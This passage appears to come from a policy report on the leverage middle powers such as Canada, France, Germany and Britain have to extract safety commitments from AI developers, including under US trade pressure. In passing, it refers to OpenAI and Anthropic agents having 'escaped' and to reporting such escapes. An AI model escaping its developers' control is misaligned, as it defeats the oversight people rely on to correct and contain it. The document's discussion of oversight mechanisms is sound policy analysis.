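Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and IAPP reported speculation that it would take place in July. The hosts could invite only companies that have published a safety framework and agree to name the outside testers of each new model. The Swiss could do this easily and without legislation. But it would exclude Mistral unless it published a framework first, so France would probably object.

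### Canada's censure of OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules but had not told the police. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa, according to INsauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). They met on 24 February. Lethbridge News Now's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that the company offered no substantial new safety measures.

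Two days later, OpenAI made an offer in a letter to Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, promised a direct contact for Canadian police and referrals to local helplines. She also promised better detection of banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the first account to the police under its current rules. But the company had made those rules more flexible several months earlier, so the minister cannot take credit for the most important change.

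On 4 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to provide a report on the new detection systems, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Solomon also planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine the company's model. Lethbridge News Now (2026) reports that by the end of April the institute was still trying to get access to OpenAI's safety protocols, and that Solomon wanted to study the company's information before regulating.

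There is no public sign that OpenAI has reversed these changes, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it now reports dangerous users more often. The company was less cooperative about sharing evidence. British Columbia sued it in California in September, arguing that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI also went to court to resist the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

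In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It then failed to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

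OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect users' privacy and defend itself in court. But the case suggests that censure can quickly get a company to make inexpensive changes, and is much less effective when compliance might expose it to large damages. Solomon had also refused to rule out legislation, so even the quick changes may be partly due to the threat of a law.

### Whether voluntary promises lead to law

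Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a first step. When the Seoul commitments came out, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national laws. This has partly happened. GovAI describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. According to Stelling and colleagues, California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

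Critics see the commitments as a substitute for law. The Midas Project warns that companies can improve their reputations by making promises they don't keep. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for real regulation. Britain is the critics' best example, since it helped secure the Seoul commitments but has not passed the binding requirements its government later promised. But TIME notes reports that Britain delayed this legislation in order to align itself with the Trump administration, so it might not have legislated even without the commitments.

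The Californian approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks, and it does not stop them from removing a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. To make clause IV binding, a legislature would have to define the threshold itself or require a regulator's approval before a company could weaken it.

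## Domestic AI companies and research talent

Mistral did not publish its safety framework in time for the Paris summit, although France, its home state, was the host. A government ought to have more power over a domestic company than over OpenAI, because it writes the laws the company operates under, buys its products and may own shares in it. But the companies that middle powers host mostly don't build the most capable models, and ministers want them to grow. A strict French rule for Mistral alone would hold back a company that France is trying to promote and would not affect models trained in California.

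Mistral is a domestic champion, an AI company that its home government supports as a national asset. Safety terms for champions are still worth having, particularly since Mistral releases the weights of many of its models. Mistral is also raising billions of euros to reach the frontier, and a government can probably secure a requirement to test its models more easily before it gets there than after.

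### Who owns Mistral and who buys from it

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The South Korean memory maker Samsung led the round. ASML had led the previous one a year earlier, investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. Samsung and ASML, two of the companies that give middle powers their place in the chip supply chain, now both own part of Mistral.

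Mistral also lists public investors, including Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, alongside American ones such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, as the European Commission's. The whole round bought about 14% of the company (€3bn ÷ €21bn), so no government came close to a controlling vote through it.

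The Commission is in an awkward position because it enforces the AI Act against Mistral while its fund holds a stake in the company. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, which should keep the two roles separate in daily business. But restricting a Mistral model would still reduce the value of the fund's stake.

France also supports Mistral as a customer. Its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement that lets it use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Bpifrance is partnering with Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX on a planned computing campus near Paris of up to 1.4 GW, where Mistral would be a main user. The stated aims of these deals are control over data and independence from American suppliers.

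The ministry, as a military customer, could easily ask for more. It could refuse to use any model that outside testers had not examined, and require reports when a model misbehaves. But it has few other suppliers to turn to. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a French supplier became more valuable to France, which made it harder for France to threaten to do without one.

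### The dispute over the AI Act in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, EU negotiators settling the final text of the AI Act were working on a tiered approach, with some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. In November, French, German and Italian officials came out against binding rules for the models themselves, and a negotiating session broke up. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing that developers follow a code of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model, with no penalties at first.

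Mistral was seven months old and had a few dozen staff. One of its advisers, Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, warned that the Act could kill the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate how people use a model, since the same model can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. Germany had its own national champion, Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg.

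The company's argument had some merit, because the cost of complying is largely fixed and so weighs more on a start-up than on Google. But the tiered approach already addressed much of this by reserving the expensive duties for models that a start-up could not yet afford to train. And a rule on uses would do nothing about a dangerous ability that anyone could unlock in a freely available model.

If either side had leverage in France's dealings with Mistral in 2023, it was the company. Mistral seems to have had nothing to withhold except its own success, but that was apparently enough. The French government had no other company with a serious chance of competing with OpenAI, so it stood to lose a lot if Mistral failed or left. Under Nash's bargaining solution, a government in that position makes the concession instead of receiving it.

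Lobbying probably does not explain everything. Italy joined the other two without a comparable company to protect. President Macron also seems to have believed the argument, because he complained after the deal that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented.

The champions got only part of what they wanted. The agreement of 9 December 2023 kept binding duties in both tiers, with some relief for freely licensed models. France, Germany and Italy, which have about 47% of the EU's population, needed only one more country to block the law, since blocking takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. They decided not to try, and all the member states approved the text in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral soon passed the threshold for systemic risk anyway, using about twice the computing that triggers the stricter duties to train its Large 2 model,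 released that July.

Governments that defend a domestic AI company cannot count on it to stay independent. Within three months of the deal on the EU AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and members of the European Parliament who had listened to its case for European independence felt misled. Aleph Alpha has since agreed to join a Canadian company.

### What Canada asked of Cohere

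Cohere is an AI company founded in Toronto in 2019. It focuses more on models for businesses and governments than on models for consumers, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). In December 2024 the Canadian government offered Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in Canada, and in August 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in the public service.

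On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government promised to buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. This is probably the largest stake Ottawa has taken in a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). In return, Cohere made five commitments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing there. It will also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, pay for research partnerships and create openings for students, and "keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute" on safe AI.

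The last commitment is the only one about safety, and it is the vaguest. Anyone can count jobs or check where a company has its headquarters, but it would be difficult to show that Cohere had stopped "working with" an institute if the two were still in any contact. Because the commitment is to "keep" working with the institute, the company has probably promised nothing new.

Ottawa missed an opportunity to make one payment conditional on Cohere giving the institute every major model a month before release. Unlike most government agreements with developers, this deal lets the government withhold money after signing, because Ottawa will pay in stages and require regular progress reports. The condition would have been a small burden on Cohere, and the institute would have gained practice with a more cooperative developer than OpenAI.

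The published commitments may not be the whole contract. A few days after the announcement, BetaKit reported that investors were still asking what milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government gets. Ottawa's stake will be too small to give it voting control. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) cites a valuation of about C$27 billion for the combined company, reported in April. At that valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy about 6%, and less if the price has risen. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere told investors the round could reach $7 billion. Ottawa would then provide less than a quarter of the money, and the company could perhaps have raised a smaller sum without it.

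The AI minister, Evan Solomon, presents such stakes as a way to stop companies from leaving. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys 2026) mentions two AI companies, Taalas and Tenstorrent, as examples of the kind of loss Solomon wants to prevent. It also reports an objection from Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, that the government will regulate companies whose shares it holds and whose products it buys. If a new safety rule reduced Cohere's value by 10%, taxpayers would lose up to C$160 million on paper, and the minister who proposed the rule would have to explain the loss.

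A government with a board seat might learn things a regulator doesn't, such as a worrying test result months before the public hears of it. The value of this access would depend on the control rights, which Ottawa has not explained, and on whether the government's representative would pass such news to the safety institute or withhold it out of concern for the share price.

### Germany's one-euro share

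Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and agreed on terms in September. The new company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. BetaKit reports that Cohere, as the larger company, is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, and that the Schwarz Group, a German retailer that owns part of Aleph Alpha, pledged €500 million.

In November the German government confirmed that it would buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. The stake would come with extensive special rights, according to Knauth (2026) in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. This amounts to a golden share, a holding that gives a state powers far beyond what it paid for, such as a veto over a sale. Germany did not disclose the rights, but a ministry spokesman said the company had committed to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment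 there. The government is also considering a larger stake.

A golden share is the most promising of these instruments for a government that wants safety terms. It costs almost nothing, it lasts, and it could include a right to delay the release of a model that failed an agreed test. No middle power has obtained such a right from a frontier developer.

However, EU law limits such golden shares. The Court of Justice struck down many in the 2000s because they discouraged investors from other countries. It upheld Belgium's in 2002 because the minister could intervene only to protect energy supplies, within fixed deadlines and subject to court review. A German veto would be legally safer if it also had a written test, a short deadline and a right of appeal. A general power to protect "digital sovereignty" would be easier to challenge than a power to hold back a model that helps people make a nerve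 agent.

Timing also favoured Germany, because Cohere wanted the merger and still needed regulatory approval when it made its promises. Cohere (2026) advertised the "unique governance safeguards" in its merger announcement, which suggests that it expected customers to like them.

### Which levers have produced safety terms

A home state has other ways to influence a champion. They differ in how directly a government could use them for safety.

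| Lever | What the state could withhold or require | Example | Main subject of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or investment | Later payments | Canada and Cohere | Jobs, computing, headquarters |
| Public contracts | Purchases of untested models | France and Mistral | Control of data and infrastructure |
| Golden share | Consent to major decisions | Germany and Cohere | Jobs, research, investment |
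| Investment screening | Approval of a foreign buyer | A possible future sale of Mistral | National security |
| Company law | Approval of a new structure | Delaware, California and OpenAI | Safety oversight |

Investment screening protects a state mainly when someone tries to buy the company. France can review a purchase by a non-European investor who takes control of a sensitive business or passes a threshold, normally 25% of the votes in an unlisted company. Investors in the 2026 round together bought only 14% of Mistral, so none could have passed the threshold through that round alone. If an American company later bid for all of Mistral, the minister could ask for strict protection of its unreleased models, but he could not use the review to regulate Mistral while it stayed French.

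The strongest example of governments gaining leverage through company law comes from two American states. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. They used this position to obtain commitments that a safety committee under the non-profit parent would keep the power to halt a model's release, and that directors of the business would consider only the organisation's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety.

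Delaware has about a million people, fewer than Montreal. It got terms that Canada has not because OpenAI badly wanted a permission that only state officials could give, and refusing would have done them little harm. The law also let them insist on safety because they were protecting the charity's purpose, which was safe AI. The terms are weaker because OpenAI's own committee decides when to use its power. But the case suggests that a government does best when it bargains over a company's legal structure while the company wants to change it.

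France or Canada could create similar moments. French law already lets a company write a social mission into its statutes and have an independent body check whether it follows the mission. A public investor could require a company to adopt safety as such a mission before investing in it again. The company would give up some freedom in return for money it wants, and later managers could not drop the mission as quietly as they could a voluntary promise.

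### What Britain can require of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's headquarters and leadership are in London. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. British ministers set no safety conditions, and they had little power to do so at the time.

Today the company must obey the same British laws as any other employer, such as those on data protection, competition and employment. No British statute requires it to report that an agent has escaped or to wait before a release, and its cooperation with AISI is voluntary, as OpenAI's is.

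The National Security and Investment Act might give ministers some leverage. It covers purchases of assets such as software and technical know-how, and can apply to transfers within a corporate group. If Google moved technology from its London subsidiary to California, ministers could try to review the transfer. But they would have to show that it gave someone new control over the technology and created a security risk. Google would reply that it has controlled the subsidiary since 2014.

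Even without an AI statute, Britain could help DeepMind's staff speak up about AI risks. British law already protects workers who report a danger to people's health or safety, and makes it easier for them to report to official bodies on a list that ministers can change by order. If ministers added AISI to that list for AI risks, an engineer in London could tell it about a suppressed test result with clear legal protection. AISI would then have a source of information that doesn't depend on the company's consent.

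Parliament could go further and regulate the development of models in Britain as well as their sale. It could require anyone who develops or uses a frontier model in a British office to give AISI access to it, even if the company does not plan to release it. The EU's law is hard to apply to a model that engineers use only in San Francisco. Such a British law would cover much of the work of DeepMind's London researchers, and DeepMind could not avoid it by postponing a launch.

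Google could respond to British demands by giving its London teams less sensitive work or by moving projects to California. It would be reluctant to do so because many of its researchers have homes and families in London. Britain's leverage therefore depends partly on how much developers want to employ people there.

### Researchers as an asset

London, Paris, Toronto and Montreal all have large AI research communities, but their sizes are hard to compare because institutes count their members differently. Mila, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, counts about 1,400 researchers, including many students. Paris has public research centres and a Meta laboratory that trained some of Mistral's first staff. London has DeepMind, several strong universities and AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded there in 2026, and OpenAI plans to make the city its largest research centre outside the United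 States.

A few dozen AI researchers can matter more to a developer than a data centre, but a free country can't stop them from leaving. The Canadian constitution gives every citizen the right to leave, and EU treaties let workers take jobs in other member states. China has reportedly made some AI researchers hand in their passports. A British minister should not do the same to make OpenAI accept a safety term, and would lose in court if they tried.

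In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his students in Toronto built the image-recognition system that started the current AI boom. Google bought their small company the next year, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Canadian taxpayers had helped pay for the research, but the government had nothing to bargain with when the researchers left.

Talent visas give a government little leverage over AI developers, even though it can decide whom to admit. Britain has a Global Talent visa for leading researchers, and Canada promised a faster route for skilled workers in the United States after Washington put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas in 2025. Several countries offer such inducements at once, and the offers go to researchers rather than developers. A researcher with a Global Talent visa may work for anyone, so a developer that hires one owes the government nothing for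 the visa.

The Home Office has some power over employers, because a company needs a licence to sponsor most other skilled workers from abroad. But it grants and withdraws these licences under immigration rules, and a court would probably not let it withdraw one because a company had refused to let its model be tested. Even if a court allowed this, the people refused entry might work for the same developer in San Francisco.

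Research talent passes the first of the five tests, value over the alternative, but fails the other four. A government would harm its own universities by driving researchers away. It does not control where they work, it cannot lawfully make their freedom conditional on a safety term, and they can leave at any time. Employers can retain them more easily. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that bar some British staff from joining a rival for up to a year after they resign.

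Researchers can also bargain on their own behalf. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew it because the protesters would have been hard to replace. A government can't direct such protests, but it can protect the people who take part, for example by limiting contract terms that punish them for criticising a former employer.

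A large research office also makes a developer more reluctant to leave the country, which helps the government enforce other demands. Suppose a British law requiring access for AISI would cost a company £20 million a year, while closing its London office would cost £200 million in lost staff and disrupted projects. The company would complain but obey. If it had only a sales team in London, it might well threaten to leave. But ministers benefit from this reluctance only if they pass such laws, and they have mostly treated each new office as a success in itself.

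## United States pressure on allies' AI and digital rules

If Britain gave AISI a legal right to examine every frontier model, Google would probably not leave London, but it could complain to the US government, which could put tariffs on British cars. A rule that places little burden on an American developer may therefore do considerable harm to the country that makes it, because the US government can respond through trade, visas, defence or the supply of technology.

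### How retaliation changes the arithmetic

American penalties can reverse a bargain over a building site, as they did in the example of chip-making machines. A government that would lose 10 without a deal got a concession of 5 for its site. If Washington would make it lose another 30 for turning an American company away, the result is:

*½ × (20 − 40) = −10*

The government now pays the developer 10.

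The threat can also stop a government from asking for a safety term. In another earlier example, a term was worth 12 to the government and cost it 10 in lost investment, for a net gain of 2. If Washington might respond with a penalty of 30, the government should drop the term if it thinks the risk is above 2/30, or about 7%. A general law that cost no investment would still be worth passing at a risk of up to 40% (12/30). The developer would lose only 10 in either case.

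The Commission could fine Anthropic at most $138 million under the AI Act in 2026. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on that trade would come to €5.3 billion, about forty times the fine. American importers would pay part of it, which gives Washington some reason not to carry out every tariff threat.

US retaliation often hits people who have nothing to do with AI. A trade consultant quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) says Washington tends to widen disputes by targeting unrelated exporters. In June 2026, for instance, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine because France taxes the revenue of large digital companies.

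### Washington's legal tools in late 2026

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's across-the-board tariffs did not authorise them. The administration replaced them with a 10% tariff under another law, which allows such a tariff for only 150 days (顾, 2026, *比起美国加税，欧盟的对华新规可能更“阴*). It turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 for something more lasting.

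Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalise foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. According to the law firm Taft, USTR has to take public comments and hold hearings, and has 12 months to reach a decision. It can then impose tariffs, quotas or other restrictions. Section 301 is slower than the emergency powers, under which a president could announce a tariff overnight, but it covers almost any policy. In 2026, for example, USTR opened a case against the prices Germany pays for medicines.

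In July, after a Section 301 case about forced labour, the United States put tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies. On 25 November, USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in a separate case about excess manufacturing capacity, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). That rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 Turnberry trade deal between the EU and the United States, so it would largely restore the tariffs that the court had struck down. The proposal also covers Japan and South Korea, but not Britain. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

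Neither case is about digital rules, but a government can use a tariff imposed for one reason to bargain over something else. Washington is already doing this with its steel tariffs, which have reached 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). In October, the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a POLITICO report that the United States would not lower these tariffs unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

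The secretary of state can bar a foreigner on foreign-policy grounds without a hearing. The US government can also refuse permission to export technology, and in August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models was apparently unrelated to foreign regulation, but it showed how quickly such a measure can take effect.

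### Canada's digital services tax

The administration set out its policy in a White House memorandum on 21 February 2025, describing foreign digital taxes and fines as "extortion" of American companies. It told the US Trade Representative to consider reviving old investigations into digital services taxes, and told officials to look for British and EU rules that encouraged censorship.

Canada's digital services tax was the first large test of this pressure. The tax took 3% of big digital companies' revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million a year, backdated to 2022. American companies expected to owe about US$2 billion on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

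Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than the tax was worth. It dropped the tax in return for resumed talks but got no written limit on tariffs. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement to 35%, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement. A government that has to drop a rule should at least secure a specific concession first.

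### Threats against companies, campaigners and Britain

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to PYMNTS's *US Considers Fining EU Companies in Response to Bloc's Regulatory Actions*, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies eleven days later and named nine of them, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that USTR said it would respond the same way to any other country that adopted an "EU-style strategy". There is no public sign that Washington has since restricted any of the nine. Still, the threat gives Mistral, which France wants to see grow, a reason to ask for milder treatment of its American competitors.

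On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. Such a ban is easy for Washington to impose and could worry an official who has family or job prospects in America. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bans have made any official more cautious.

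That month the United States also suspended talks on its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, a non-binding agreement signed in September. Press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration with Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards. Britain still opened its investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images four weeks later. By June 2026 the business secretary, Peter Kyle, was recommending the American deal as a model for one with the EU (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that Britain's approach to Brussels was complicating efforts to expand the two countries' trade deal (Euronews, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*, 2026).

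The dispute with the EU worsened in the summer. The European Parliament approved the Turnberry deal in June by 440 votes to 151. This left the future of the EU's digital rules open, according to Stan (2026) in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation.

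Trump had made a similar threat after an earlier Google fine, as Fortnam (2025) reported that September in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a formal notice opening the case. The EU has so far paid no tariff specifically for its digital rules, although it may be paying higher steel tariffs than it otherwise would.

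### Rules dropped, delayed and kept

| Rule | Outcome by December 2026 | Likelier cause of any change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Dropped | American pressure |
| EU bill on liability for harm caused by AI | Dropped | Unclear |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Delayed | European industry and late technical standards |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Delayed | Unclear |
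| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Kept | No change |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Kept and enforced | No change |

The Canadian case is clear because of its timing and because Canada had defended the tax until that weekend. The EU's withdrawal of its liability bill is harder to explain. The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the day Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris summit. But it must have made the decision before he spoke, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic had opposed the bill. The Commission said it did not expect legislators to agree, which was plausible, though it may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new US administration.

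European companies probably did more than the US government to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. In July 2025 more than forty of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The standards companies needed to comply were also late. If American pressure had been decisive, the Commission would more likely have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. The US government had lobbied against the Code of Practice that spells out those duties, but the Commission published it anyway and gained its enforcement powers on schedule.

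British ministers reportedly delayed the bill to stay close to Washington, but the government's wish to attract data centres could also explain the delay. Minutes or letters showing what ministers feared would help settle the question. Without them, researchers could compare Britain with similar countries that Washington had not threatened, or check whether ministers revived the bill after the pressure eased.

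A list of laws also leaves out small changes in enforcement. The European Commission reportedly delayed its September 2025 fine on Google by several days because its trade commissioner objected. Delays like this are hard to detect, and the Commission might soften a decision without giving trade as the reason.

In these disputes, Washington objected to taxes, competition fines and speech rules, which cost companies more or matter more to American voters than safety terms for frontier models do. The closest it came to opposing a safety term was asking developers to withhold new models from AISI, a request it dropped within weeks. The Commission may soon provide a better test of how Washington responds to such terms, because it could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents shortly before the tariff hearings.

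### Whether the rules discriminate against American companies

In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), US Trade Representative Greer complains that the EU keeps targeting the most competitive American companies, and he calls recent orders about Google's Android and search services a form of forced technology transfer. USTR had earlier contrasted the EU's treatment of American companies with the freedom European service companies have in the United States. The European Commission replies that its laws apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

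The Digital Markets Act can be described as targeting American companies or as regulating market power neutrally, and both descriptions are partly right. The act doesn't mention nationality, but five of the first six companies it covered have their headquarters in the United States, and legislators who choose a size threshold know roughly which companies it will cover. But the largest platforms are American, so any rule aimed at their market power would mostly affect American companies.

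The charge of discrimination against American companies is weaker against the AI Act, because the Act also binds the French developer Mistral and because California and New York have passed their own safety laws for frontier developers. The complaint about technology transfer could cause more trouble, since Washington could object to the Commission's power to demand source code and weights even if European developers had to hand over the same things. The Commission could reduce this risk by examining models on the developer's own premises where possible.

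### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's strongest legal defence is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on the other country's access to services markets, investment and public contracts. American technology companies earn a lot in Europe, so restrictions on services could hurt them badly.

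Refusing to lower steel tariffs until Brussels relaxes a law seems to fit the definition of coercion. But a qualified majority of member states, normally 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion is taking place. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the think tank GTPO, argues that political hesitation blocks the process at this step. It proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion is taking place while member states keep control of the response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) similarly concludes that the real constraint is political.

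EU member states disagree because they depend on the United States to different degrees. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, reports that France is eager to replace American technology, while Poland and other eastern countries hesitate, often for national security reasons. Governments that rely on American troops to deter Russia will not readily risk a trade war over technology companies such as Google.

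The French version of the GTPO paper, Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, also proposes that member states share the costs of retaliation. Suppose Washington's penalty of 30 fell on a country with a tenth of the EU's economy. If all members shared the cost in proportion to the size of their economies, that country would pay only 3 for a safety term worth 12 to it. The other members would pay the remaining 27, and would be more willing to do so if the term also protected them.

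The instrument has never been used, and Washington has little reason to fear it in a dispute over incident reports. The threat to use it is more believable when the stakes are higher. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to take over Greenland, and some European leaders called for using the instrument. He withdrew the tariff threat within days, though falling share prices and opposition in Congress may have influenced him more than those calls did.

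### Copying American rules

A government could avoid much of this conflict by asking only for what American law already requires, since the US government would find it hard to call such a rule anti-American. Britain or Canada, for example, could require copies of the safety frameworks and incident reports that large developers must already produce under California law.

The main risk is that American rules may change. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. An ally should therefore write the duty into its own statute instead of referring to California's. It could also copy the new federal rule on reporting security incidents. Washington would find it awkward to call a copy of its own rule unreasonable, although it could object to sharing sensitive reports with foreigners. This approach cannot give an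 ally the right to delay a release, because California has no such right.

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers might resist pressure better together. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to cooperate instead of competing for the favour of great powers. Alex Amadori and three co-authors had gone much further in 2025, proposing that middle powers jointly restrict trade with countries that kept trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and increase the pressure as the coalition grew.

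A larger group would make retaliation more expensive for Washington, since tariffs on ten countries raise prices for Americans more than tariffs on one. But Washington could offer exemptions to individual members that leave the group. Suppose a term is worth 12 to each member, and the tariffs would cost each member 30. A member that accepted an exemption would give up the 12 but avoid losing the 30, for a net gain of 18. Britain already has such an advantage, because it is outside the case that threatens the EU, Japan and South Korea with new tariffs.

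The members would therefore need to share losses, as the French paper suggests for the EU, and sign a treaty that deterred them from leaving. Outside the EU, they have no common budget to cover the losses and no court that could enforce the treaty. The threat of joint sanctions over superintelligence is hard to believe for the same reason, and because several likely members depend on American troops. Governments might risk such sanctions after an AI disaster, but probably not before one.

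A coalition with smaller aims would be more credible. For example, ten governments could adopt a common form for reporting AI incidents and accept one another's test results. Washington would gain little by punishing this, and members would gain little by leaving.

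## What governments have obtained in signed agreements

Despite American pressure, a government can still ask for a safety term in an agreement that a developer is willing to sign. Since February 2025, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore have signed memoranda of understanding with AI developers. These are statements of intended cooperation that normally have no legal force. The published memoranda cover safety research in some detail, but none contains a safety duty precise enough for an outsider to check.

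### What the texts contain

Under the first of Britain's agreements, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides explore how AI could help people use public services online, continue Anthropic's research with AISI, and plan to use the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. That June, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) added defence to the subjects covered. One of its firmer promises is that Cohere will give researchers on two government fellowship programmes access to its latest models.

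The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is more tentative. OpenAI "may" explore a role in the AI Growth Zones and "may" share more technical information with AISI. Two months later, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, which it has since paused.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, is the most detailed British agreement and gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic (2026), signed in April, deals mostly with infrastructure and local industry.

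| Agreement | Government offers | Developer offers | Nearest thing to a safety term | Binding | Checks | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government and Anthropic | Work on online public services | Usage data, tools for start-ups | Continued research with AISI | No | None | None |
| UK government and Cohere | Possible pilots, defence cooperation | Models and support for fellows | Possible research with AISI | No | None | None |
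| UK government and OpenAI | Possible roles in public services and Growth Zones | Help with adoption and infrastructure | Possible information-sharing programme | No | None | None |
| UK government and Google DeepMind | Public-service projects, help with laboratories and datasets | Engineers, science models for researchers | Priority technical access for AISI | No | None | None |
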